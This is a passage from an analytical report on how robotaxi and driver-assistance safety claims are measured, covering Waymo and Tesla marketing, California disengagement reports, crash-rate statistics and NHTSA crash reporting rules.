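Waymo has also missed targets. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, it planned to expand to more than 20 additional cities during 2026. By the end of October it was operating in 15 cities, which is fast growth but well short of the plan. The delay mostly affects investors, because Waymo passengers pay for rides that are already available, while a Tesla owner who paid in advance for autonomy may sell the car before the feature arrives.

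Waymo uses its safety record to sell rides. It offers parents "peace of mind" when their teenagers ride alone, and in its partnership with the Las Vegas Raiders football team it promotes its cars as an alternative to driving home after a game. Parents have good reason to care about the record, and there is nothing improper about advertising it unless Waymo's cars are less safe than it claims or the company leaves out something that would change a customer's mind.

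Taneja's remark shows that Tesla also uses safety as a selling point. But Tesla's safety record, unlike Waymo's, is for drivers and software together, and Tesla compares it with a figure that makes it look better than it is. Waymo's marketing supports a service that already works without a driver. Tesla has a real product as well, but most of its market value depends on things it hasn't yet delivered, and customers have already paid for some of them.

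### Why buyers can't judge safety for themselves

Passengers notice if a car is late, dirty or jerky, but injury crashes are too rare for them to notice its crash rate. Someone who takes two five-mile taxi rides every day travels 3,650 miles a year. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, those rides would involve one injury crash in about 73 years. At Waymo's own rate of 0.67, they would involve one in about 409 years. A passenger who rides for a year without incident therefore learns almost nothing about which rate applies.

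Drivers who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) learn something about its safety from having to take over. But a month without taking over is weak evidence about the rare mistake that could kill someone, and it may lead them to stop watching the road.

The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that if used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, and sellers of good cars may leave the market. A robotaxi company has the same problem. It can spend billions making its cars safer, but it won't recover the money if customers and regulators think every company's cars are about equally safe. A company with an excellent record therefore has a commercial reason to advertise it.

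Unfortunately, a company with a poor record can make the same claim. Let B be the benefit to the company of being believed, p the chance that somebody exposes the claim as false, and L what the company then loses. If money is its only concern, it gains from making a false claim whenever

B > p × L

Suppose half of all robotaxi companies are safer than human drivers, and every company claims to be. A customer then learns nothing from the claim, because the chance that a company making it is safe is still 50 percent. If the threat of punishment stops nine out of ten unsafe companies from making the claim, that chance rises to about 91 percent.

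Tesla can gain a great deal from a false safety claim. If the claim raised its market value by $15 billion and had a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the expected loss would outweigh the gain only if exposure cost the company more than $150 billion. This calculation overstates the incentive to make such a claim, since the shares would probably fall again once the truth came out, but any executives who had sold theirs in the meantime would keep the money. Ordinary penalties are far smaller than $150 billion. In 2025 a jury awarded $243 million over a fatal Florida crash involving Autopilot, and Tesla appealed.

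The risk of federal punishment has also been low. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. As of May 2026, the commission had taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

### Costly signals and cheap ones

A company can make its safety claim more believable by doing something that would be expensive if the claim were false. Economists call this a costly signal, an idea Michael Spence developed in the 1970s. The action has to cost an unsafe company more than a safe one, but it doesn't have to be expensive for both.

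A company can give customers evidence that its cars are safe by accepting liability for crashes. Suppose two companies each drive 100 million miles a year and promise to pay $500,000 for every injury crash, whoever is at fault. The first has Waymo's injury crash rate, so it has 67 of these crashes and pays about $34 million, while the second has the human rate, so it has 377 and pays about $189 million. If the promise brings in $100 million of extra business, only the first company can afford to make it, so customers can reasonably conclude that a company making such a promise is the safer one.

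| Signal | Why it costs an unsafe company more | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the driver | Nobody in the car can correct the software's mistakes | Throughout its public ride service | In some robotaxis, but not in customers' cars |
| Accepting liability | It pays for more crashes | Runs its own cars, so it can't blame a driver | Runs its own robotaxis, but holds FSD customers responsible for supervising |
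| Buying insurance | Premiums rise with claims | Has a partnership with Allianz Partners for Europe | One insurer charges about half as much per mile when FSD is on |
| Releasing crash data | Outsiders can discover a poor record | Publishes its data and methods | Publishes totals and keeps the underlying crash data secret |
| Quoting a multiple, a mileage total or a forecast | It costs little more unless someone punishes false claims | "20x fewer" serious crashes | "10x safer" |

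Removing the driver is probably the strongest signal in the table, but its strength depends on how far the cars drive. At the human crash rate, Tesla's nearly 2 million unsupervised miles would have produced seven or eight injury crashes. At $500,000 each, these would have cost less than $4 million, far less than a 1 percent change in Tesla's market value. Waymo's 271 million miles would have produced more than 1,000 such crashes and cost over $500 million. A company that wanted to impress investors could afford to take the driver out of a few dozen unsafe cars for a few months, but it would be much harder to do this with thousands of cars for several years.

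The worst outcome for a robotaxi company is losing its permit. Cruise's suspension took all its driverless cars off California's roads. Tesla's main business is less exposed to this risk. If an FSD customer crashes, Tesla can point to its warnings that the driver must supervise, and it can keep selling cars while the case proceeds. But this legal position also weakens its safety claim, because a company confident that its software was ten times safer than a person could offer to pay for the crashes the software caused.

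Insurance is useful evidence about safety because the insurer risks its own money. Insurers have studied Waymo's claims history, and an insurer's discount for FSD suggests that it expects fewer or cheaper claims while the software is on. But an insurer may also cut prices to attract customers, and the discount doesn't show what would happen if the person supervising the car stopped watching. Waymo's arrangement with Allianz Partners is harder to interpret because the announcement doesn't include the premium, so outsiders can't tell whether the insurer thinks the cars are safe or is charging enough to cover the risk that they aren't.

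Releasing crash data does little harm to a safe company and a lot to an unsafe one, so keeping it secret looks suspicious. If Tesla's detailed crash data supported its claims, publishing the data would be an easy way to answer its critics. Tesla might have an innocent reason for withholding it, such as a fear that rivals or lawyers would use it, but the company could publish crash counts and miles driven by type of road without revealing how its software works.

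Waymo's safety disclosures are also incomplete. Its September 2026 figures covered five metropolitan areas (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco), although it was operating in about three times as many cities. The reported 82 percent reduction in injury crashes therefore excludes cities such as Nashville. Leaving out new cities may change the overall result very little because they have few miles, but they are also where the software has the least local experience.

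### What a commercial motive does and doesn't show

Companies that sell self-driving technology want people to think it is safe, but their claims can still be true. The makers of seat belts and airbags profited from saying that these saved lives, and they were right. A commercial motive can even lead a company to produce better evidence. Waymo might never have paid researchers to compare its cars with human drivers if it hadn't needed to convince regulators and passengers. Its critics may also have motives, such as selling competing products or winning lawsuits.

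Companies have a financial motive to choose the comparison that makes them look best. This matters less when outsiders can redo the calculation. With Waymo's data, they can choose a different outcome or human benchmark and check whether the result holds. Tesla's critics have to rely mostly on the totals Tesla chooses to release, so they can show that a comparison is unfair but often can't calculate a fair one.

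## What disengagement counts and mileage totals can show

Before robotaxi companies had driven far enough to have a meaningful crash rate, people compared them by how often their test drivers took over and how many miles their cars had covered. Both figures still appear in announcements and news stories. The number of takeovers mostly reflects how a company runs its tests. The number of miles is more useful because it shows how much anyone can conclude from the company's crash record, which for deaths is very little.

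### What California asked companies to count

In 2014 California began requiring companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements once a year. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, a company had to report a disengagement when its technology failed and the autonomous mode shut off, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car with no driver, the rule covered any case in which safety required switching the technology off.

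The last reports cover the year to the end of November 2025. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in that time, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog worked out averages for three of them in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go…*

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
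|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog used Nuro's low average to argue that Uber's plan to offer robotaxis running Nuro's software was reckless. The California DMV had warned that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Taken at face value, the averages mean that Zoox's software is three times as good as Waymo's, and that Waymo's in 2025 was worse than Cruise's in 2020. Cruise claimed one "reportable disengagement" per 28,520 miles that year, as the trade publication The Robot Report noted at the time. A good average in 2020 evidently didn't predict which company would still be running driverless cars. Cruise lost its driverless permit in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, while Waymo now gives more than a million driverless rides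 a month in California.

### Why the number misleads

Each company decides when its drivers should take over and, according to The Robot Report, what counts as a disengagement. Suppose two firms run identical software on identical roads for 100,000 miles each. Firm A tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, and they do so 50 times, or once every 2,000 miles. Firm B tells its drivers to take over only when a collision is imminent, and they do so 5 times, or once every 20,000 miles. Firm B's reported rate looks ten times better, although the software is the same.

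Firm B's tests are also more dangerous. In both fleets the software heads for a collision five times, but Firm A's drivers have usually taken over before it gets close. If Firm B's drivers react too late in one in five of those cases, and Firm A's in one in fifty, Firm B should expect 1 crash over the 100,000 miles and Firm A should expect 0.1. A company could therefore improve its published average by making its tests less safe.

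Disengagement rates also depend on the difficulty of the route. For example, a program might need help once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs. A company that did 90 percent of its testing of that program in the suburbs would average about 6,900 miles per disengagement, while one that did 90 percent downtown would average about 1,100.

California's count also left out paid driverless service. A company needs a deployment permit to sell driverless rides, and it didn't have to report disengagements for miles driven under that permit. Waymo drove 61.5 million such miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo presumably still tests with a driver on board when it thinks something isn't ready yet, such as new software or driving on unfamiliar roads. As a company's software improves, its easiest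 driving moves into the paid service and drops out of the average.

Even an honest count on comparable roads wouldn't show a passenger how safe the car is, because nobody knows how many takeovers prevented a crash. Waymo's 174 disengagements work out to 52 per million miles. If one in ten would otherwise have ended in an injury crash, the software alone would have had about 5.2 injury crashes per million miles, worse than the 3.77 Waymo gives for human drivers. If only one in a hundred would have, the rate would be about 0.5, far better than the human rate.

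Most companies accepted that the disengagement figures were misleading, even as some advertised their own. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls them "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. The article also mentions that Waymo had blogged about improving from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement.

### Comparing a company with itself

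Disengagement counts are more useful for comparisons within one company. If the same drivers follow the same instructions on the same routes, and a new software release needs half as many takeovers as the old one, the software has probably improved. Engineers can also estimate afterwards what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, a practice described in *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's study for the research institute RAND. These estimates let a company separate the takeovers that prevented a crash from those that only relieved the driver's worry.

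Outsiders rarely know whether a company's routes and its instructions to drivers stayed the same from one year to the next. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro reported 103 disengagements in the first year and 244 in the second, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for such a large drop. But Nuro may have moved to harder roads or told its drivers to be more careful, and either could have lowered the average even if the software got no worse.

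Tesla never had to include customers' use of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in these reports, because California exempted anything below Level 3. The company does track miles between driver interventions internally, and former employees told Reuters that two large screens in a Utah office showed the number. One said it "would go up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Two said the software remained erratic as the Austin robotaxi launch approached, and that each update improved some behaviour and made other behaviour worse.

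These recollections include no numbers, and slow progress can be hard to see in a noisy average. They do suggest that Tesla had a direct measure of how often people had to correct FSD while its executives were telling investors that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Publishing that measure for each release, with the rules for counting an intervention, would have given customers better evidence of improvement than a comparison with the average American vehicle.

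Some Tesla owners log their own drives on volunteer-run websites such as the FSD Community Tracker. These logs can show that a release has a common fault. They are weaker evidence of how far FSD can go between serious mistakes, because each owner decides which takeovers to call critical, and owners who log their drives may be more enthusiastic or more watchful than average. The mix of drivers and roads can also change with each release. If the keenest owners install an update first, the average distance between critical takeovers may rise and then fall while the software stays the same.

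### What replaced the disengagement report

California dropped its requirement for disengagement reports when it adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers.

Companies now report a takeover only if a test driver stepped in because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stopped the software from driving reliably. Commenters had proposed this narrower measure to spare companies the burden of reporting harmless events. It still leaves room for judgement. If a car starts to turn into the wrong lane while all its sensors and computers are working normally, a company might call that a bad decision rather than a malfunction and leave the takeover out of its report.

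The other new measures depend less on anyone's opinion. Test fleets must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour, while decelerating at more than half the strength of gravity for at least half a second. A company can't reduce the count of these events by telling its test drivers to be more tolerant. Hard braking isn't always a mistake, though, since a car should brake hard if a child runs into the road.

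Companies must also report immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to drive or retrieve it. The DMV had previously learned of these from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. The rule applies to paid services as well as tests, so it covers much of the driving that was left out of the disengagement reports.

The new mileage reports may prove the most valuable. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that incident counts can't measure risk without data on how much the technology was used, and they used California's mileage records to measure that use. The new rules also require companies to report miles driven in paid service. Under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports from test fleets start on August 26, and the first quarterly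 reports from paid services are due by September 30. If the department publishes the figures, outsiders will be able to calculate California crash rates for companies that have never released their driverless mileage.

### How much a clean record proves

To work out whether a safe record might only be luck, statisticians usually treat crashes as Poisson events, which happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. Let λ be the true number of crashes per mile and n the number of miles driven. The expected number of crashes is then λn, and the chance of having exactly k crashes is

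P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k ÷ k!

The chance of having none is e^(−λn). If a car drives n miles without a crash, its true rate could still be above zero, but it probably isn't so high that a clean run would have been very unlikely. The usual cut-off is a 5 percent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives n miles without a crash, the 95 percent upper bound on its crash rate is about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 1 million miles without an injury crash is enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that a fleet's injury crash rate is below about 3 per million miles.

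California's new rules require a company testing ordinary cars to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can apply to test them without one. If it had no injury crashes in that distance, the upper bound on its injury-crash rate would still be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate Waymo uses. The requirement may well screen out companies that aren't serious, and the DMV asks for a good deal of other evidence, but the mileage alone shows almost nothing about whether the cars are as safe as human drivers.

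Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that, a self-driving fleet would need

n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years.

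Showing that the cars are somewhat better than people takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, they would have about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. Counts of around 43 commonly vary by six or seven in either direction, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to rule out luck, and a test would have only a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80 percent chance would require about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving for the same 100 cars.

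RAND's "Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test drives alone before putting them on sale, and would also need methods such as simulation and tests of specific situations. That conclusion has held up. Waymo has gathered most of its evidence while carrying paying passengers, so those rides also tested whether its cars were safe.

### Deaths in crashes with Waymo cars

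Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would die over that distance. Public reports list two fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars by then, and in both, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

The earlier crash happened in San Francisco in January 2025. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes it as the first fatal crash involving a truly driverless vehicle, because the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver. News reports at the time said a speeding car hit vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo.

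The other happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. An empty Waymo was signaling a right turn and slowing to let a pedestrian cross a driveway. A motorcycle struck its rear left corner and the rider fell into the road, according to Waymo's federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Less than a second later, another car ran over the motorcyclist and drove off, as Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reported.

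The California State Assembly also gives a total of two deaths for all self-driving companies' reports to NHTSA between 2021 and June 2026. A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026. Police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) said a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. This crash doesn't belong in the comparison because it happened after the mileage count ended and outside the five areas it covers.

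Waymo had two fatal crashes where human drivers would be expected to have three, but these numbers are much too small to show that Waymo is a third safer. At 95 percent confidence, a count of two is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2. Waymo's true fatal crash rate could therefore be anywhere from 92 percent lower than the human rate to more than twice as high.

The benchmark of three deaths is uncertain too. It covers all vehicles on all roads, while Waymo drives passenger cars in cities. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the average rate per mile, so leaving out motorcycles would lower the expected number. The national figure also counts each death once even if two vehicles collided, whereas Waymo's record includes any fatal crash in which one of its cars was hit. Counting human-driven vehicles the same way would raise the expected number. The death rate changes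 from year to year, and at the more recent rate Zipper uses, one death per 80 million miles, the expected number would be 3.4.

Leaving out crashes that other drivers caused would reduce Waymo's count of fatal crashes from two to zero, but the human benchmark would have to leave them out as well. If human drivers were to blame for half the fatal crashes they were in, the expected number would drop from three to one and a half. A fleet with the human rate would still have a 22 percent chance of having no such crashes.

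A careful human driver in the Waymo cars' position would very probably have been hit as well, and neither crash suggests that the software drove dangerously. But a car that is hit from behind can still be at fault. In 2023 NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were braking too hard without good reason, after several were rear-ended, and Cruise changed its software. Waymo gave an ordinary reason for its car slowing down in the Tempe crash, so unnecessary hard braking is an unlikely explanation there.

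These deaths therefore aren't good evidence that Waymo's cars are deadlier than human drivers, and they can't show that the cars are safer.

### When the evidence on deaths could be good enough

RAND's figure of 11 billion miles is for detecting a 20 percent improvement, and larger improvements can be detected in far fewer miles. Suppose Waymo's cars reduced deaths by 80 percent, about the same as its reported reduction in injury crashes. The comparison would need to cover enough miles for human drivers to have about 6.3 deaths on average. Over that distance, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of two deaths or fewer, while Waymo's would have an 87 percent chance.

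At the national death rate, human drivers would have 6.3 deaths in about 580 million miles. Waymo has driven a little under half that distance. It had covered more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027, or sooner if it expands its fleet as planned. If the true reduction in deaths is much smaller than 80 percent, detecting it will take far longer. The reduction might be smaller if, for example, many of the remaining deaths came from speeding drivers hitting cars that could not get out of the way.

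Injury crashes need far fewer miles because they happen far more often. Kalra and Paddock worked out the distances for three outcomes, using national rates from 2013:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event to match people | Miles to show a 20 percent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
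| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Waymo has driven far enough to detect even a 20 percent reduction in injuries. Detecting an 80 percent reduction in deaths would take 580 million miles. By the same reasoning, detecting an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes would take only about 1.7 million miles, based on Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles.

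The precision of a crash rate depends mainly on the number of crashes, not the number of miles. For counts above about 30, the margin of error, as a fraction of the rate, is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the count. Waymo has had 182 injury crashes, so the margin of error on its injury crash rate is about 15 percent. Its rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths is much less certain because it has had only three. A count of three is consistent with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8, while Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 58. The reduction could therefore be between 85 and 99 percent, which means the "20x fewer" that Waymo advertises could be as low as 7 times or more than 90 times. Even the low end would be a large improvement if the estimate for human drivers is sound.

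Waymo publishes confidence intervals of this kind for its crash rates. The intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. Driving more miles won't correct those mistakes.

### Adding old miles to new ones

The Poisson calculation assumes a constant crash rate over all the miles in the total. But Waymo keeps changing its software, its vehicles and the places it serves, so a rate calculated from the total is an average over different versions of the system and may not describe the cars in service today.

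A serious fault in a new release could easily go unnoticed in a company's overall crash rate. Suppose Waymo introduces software that doubles its injury crash rate, and finds the problem after 10 million miles. The company would expect about 13 injury crashes in those miles, compared with about 7 under the older software. Its overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.70 per million miles, which is well within the margin of error. Someone who looked at the new release separately would have roughly a two-in-three chance of noticing that its rate was too high.

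Rapid growth makes this less of a problem for Waymo, since a large share of its miles are recent. The company announced a total of about 170 million miles in March 2026, so more than a third of the present total was driven after that count. The total is less representative of the places Waymo serves, because Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89 percent of the miles. Atlanta accounts for 3 percent, and newer cities such as Nashville aren't counted.

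Vehicles also change. Waymo (2026) announced in October that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would begin carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas within weeks. The vehicle will have much in common with the rest of the fleet, so the fleet's past record is still relevant. But the new version's crash rate may differ if it has different sensors or brakes.

Cars crash less often per mile on freeways than on other roads, so adding freeway miles lowers a company's crash rate even if its software hasn't improved. Comparing that rate with human drivers' is misleading unless the human benchmark is adjusted to match. Freeway crashes can also be much more severe, because a car travelling at 65 miles per hour has nearly five times the kinetic energy it has at 30. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, so the crash reductions it publishes don't establish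 how safe its cars are on freeways.

Companies could publish separate results for each software release, city and type of road, but every split leaves fewer miles in each group and so widens the confidence intervals. This is manageable for injury crashes, because a fleet as large as Waymo's can drive a few million miles in weeks. But a single release would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before its record could show much about deaths, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

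## Crash reports, and how human crash rates are made comparable

A crash rate depends on which crashes are counted as well as how many miles are driven. Robotaxi companies have to report crashes under much stricter rules than human drivers do, so researchers who compare the two have to correct for the difference. A bad correction can make the same fleet look worse than human drivers or many times better.

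### What companies have to report

Most research on robotaxi crashes uses the reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The order covers only the companies it names, currently 106 carmakers, software suppliers and fleet operators, so car owners don't have to report anything. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, a company that fails to report fully and truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

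For driver assistance, companies must report a crash only if someone died or went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For driverless systems, they must also report any crash in which a vehicle was towed away, and many crashes that only damaged property. Before June 2025, any property damage was enough. Now the damage must be likely to exceed $1,000, unless the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

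The change mostly removed cases in which somebody bumped a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, explains that reports of minor "fender bender" incidents are less likely to help the agency's investigators. The change also means that a company's total can fall after June 2025 even if its cars crash as often as before. The effect could be large, because in 41 percent of the crashes Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

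Injury counts should be much less affected, though the new wording leaves a small gap. Waymo says companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. But as written, the order doesn't seem to require a report if, for example, a driver taps a stopped robotaxi, does $500 of damage, and gives a passenger a sore neck, but the passenger doesn't go to a hospital. Such cases are probably rare, since even light damage to a car covered in sensors can cost more than $1,000.

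Companies also have more time to report crashes than they used to. The 2023 amendment gave them five days to report less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023). The 2025 amendment extended the deadline for deaths from one day to five, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

### The 30-second window

Under NHTSA's reporting rule, a crash counts if the automation was on in the 30 seconds before the impact, or if the driver tried to switch it on in that time. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds. A carmaker must therefore report a crash even if the driver turned off the software and steered for 20 seconds before hitting a barrier. NHTSA chose a long window because handing over control between software and driver takes time, and because drivers can be confused about whether they or the software is driving. Tesla uses a five-second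 window in its own statistics.

The 30-second window suits an agency looking for defects, which would rather see some irrelevant crashes than miss a relevant one. It is less suitable for calculating a crash rate, because a report doesn't prove that the software was driving at the moment of impact, and any manual driving within the window, which may have led to the crash, isn't counted in automated miles.

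### Duplicates, redactions and missing crashes

There are more reports than crashes because companies file a new version when they learn something new, and for years the rules could require several companies to report the same collision. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, started with 3,773 filings about automated driving systems (ADS). Keeping one version of each report left 3,336. Jang then removed crashes in parking lots and cases where nobody had verified that the automation was on, which left 3,031. Merging reports of the same crash removed another 363. Many of these came from pairs of related companies, such as Cruise and General Motors, or Waymo and its contractor Transdev.

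A company can ask NHTSA not to publish the software version, whether the car was operating within its design limits, or the written account of the crash. Tesla has used this option for its robotaxis. Without the written account, an outsider may know that a car hit a cyclist but not who turned in front of whom.

Crash data for driver-assistance systems are less complete than data for robotaxis. Robotaxi companies own their cars and record almost everything the cars do. Most cars with Level 2 software belong to their drivers, and some send the manufacturer very little data, so the manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the owner complains. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a carmaker with good remote data may therefore report more crashes than one without, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that a carmaker's cars are safer.

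### Why the reports can't rank companies

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal files alone.

Some of the fourteen comments NHTSA received on the order in 2026 asked it to collect more data. NHTSA declined to add mileage, calling the order an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects and not a program for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It said collecting total mileage would change the order's focus and add to companies' work, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company. It also rejected proposals to have the reports independently verified, which would have delayed them.

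Collecting crash reports without mileage is a reasonable way to find defects, since five similar crashes at railway crossings could justify an investigation however far the cars had driven. But NHTSA expects to receive about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems, and the companies filing them presumably know how far their fleets have driven. Reporting each fleet's mileage once a month would add little work by comparison. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could require mileage then.

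Even with mileage, a comparison would depend on how researchers build the human benchmark, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out.

### Where human crashes go missing

Counts of human drivers' crashes come mainly from the police. NHTSA publishes a national sample of police reports and a complete count of fatal crashes, and states keep their own databases. Police reports don't record whether automation was on (*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, 2023), so the "human" figures include some crashes in which driver-assistance software was steering.

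States also differ in which crashes must be reported to the police. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) lists the reporting threshold as $1,000 of damage in California, $300 of damage in Arizona, and a vehicle needing a tow in Pennsylvania. Many drivers don't report crashes even when they should. NHTSA estimates that the police never learn of 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of crashes with non-fatal injuries.

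These estimates combine a telephone survey, insurance records and police data, some of it more than a decade old. Other methods produce quite different estimates. A study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars estimated that 84 percent of crashes causing more than $1,500 in damage but no injuries had no police report. In San Francisco, health officials compared hospital records with police files and found no police report for 39 percent of vehicle occupants, 28 percent of pedestrians and 33 percent of cyclists with severe injuries. NHTSA's national estimate for people with serious injuries is 6 percent. The definitions differ, but the gap suggests that a national correction may be much too small for San Francisco.

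To correct for missing crashes, researchers divide the police-reported rate by the share of crashes that people report:

corrected rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share unreported)

If 32 percent of crashes are missing, correcting for them multiplies the rate by 1.47. The multiplier is 2.5 if 60 percent are missing and 6.25 if 84 percent are. The correction for minor crashes is therefore larger and less certain. Waymo's data page attributes two figures for missing property-damage crashes to the same federal study, 60 percent and 69.7 percent. Using the second would raise the multiplier from 2.5 to 3.3.

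### One fleet, five results

A hypothetical robotaxi fleet drives 10 million miles in San Francisco and reports 90 crashes, counting every scrape, or 9 per million miles. A person would have reported 20 of those 90 to the police, or 2 per million miles. IIHS found about the same proportion among real robotaxi crashes. For human drivers on the same streets, Scanlon and colleagues calculated 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022. They also estimated the rate for crashes with any damage, first using NHTSA's figures and then using the figure from the cars with cameras.

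| Robotaxi crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Robotaxi rate | Human rate | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scrape | Police-reported | 9.0 | 5.86 | 54 percent more crashes |
| Those a person would report | Police-reported | 2.0 | 5.86 | 66 percent fewer |
| Every scrape | Any damage, using NHTSA's correction | 9.0 | 10.49 | 14 percent fewer |
| Every scrape | Any damage, using the camera study | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49 percent fewer |
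| Those a person would report | Any damage, using the camera study | 2.0 | 17.6 | 89 percent fewer |

All five results describe the same driving. The top row is unfair to the robotaxis because it counts their scrapes but leaves out most human ones. The bottom row corrects for this twice, by removing scrapes from the robotaxis' record and adding a generous estimate of them to the human record, which makes it unfair to the human drivers.

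The rows that use matching definitions still range from 14 to 66 percent. The most trustworthy of these approaches compares the robotaxi crashes that a person would have reported with the crashes that people did report. It needs no estimate of unreported crashes, and it is biased against the robotaxis because people fail to report some crashes that they should. But somebody has to judge which robotaxi crashes a person would have reported. According to Carrier Management (2026), for example, IIHS counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene.

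A subtler mistake is to apply the 60 percent figure to every crash. Many of San Francisco's police reports involve injury crashes, which people report more often, so dividing 5.86 by 0.4 overstates the human rate, giving about 14.7 crashes per million miles instead of 10.49. This would inflate the fleet's advantage from 14 percent to 39 percent.

San Francisco's police data have another flaw that works in the opposite direction. California doesn't require local police to send the state reports of damage-only crashes. In Scanlon and colleagues' figures, 71 percent of crashed vehicles in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, were in damage-only crashes, compared with only 32 percent in San Francisco. San Francisco may have more injury crashes because so many people walk and cycle there, but a difference this large suggests that many minor crashes never reached the state database.

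### Building a human benchmark

The benchmark paper by Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, shows how much each choice matters. Someone in a hurry might take the number of police-reported crashes in the United States and divide it by the miles Americans drive. Matching the figure to a robotaxi's driving in San Francisco more than triples it:

| Step | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|
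| Crashes, whole country | 1.86 |
| Crashed vehicles, whole country | 3.29 |
| San Francisco County only | 4.24 |
| Cars and light trucks only | 4.39 |
| Without freeways | 5.86 |

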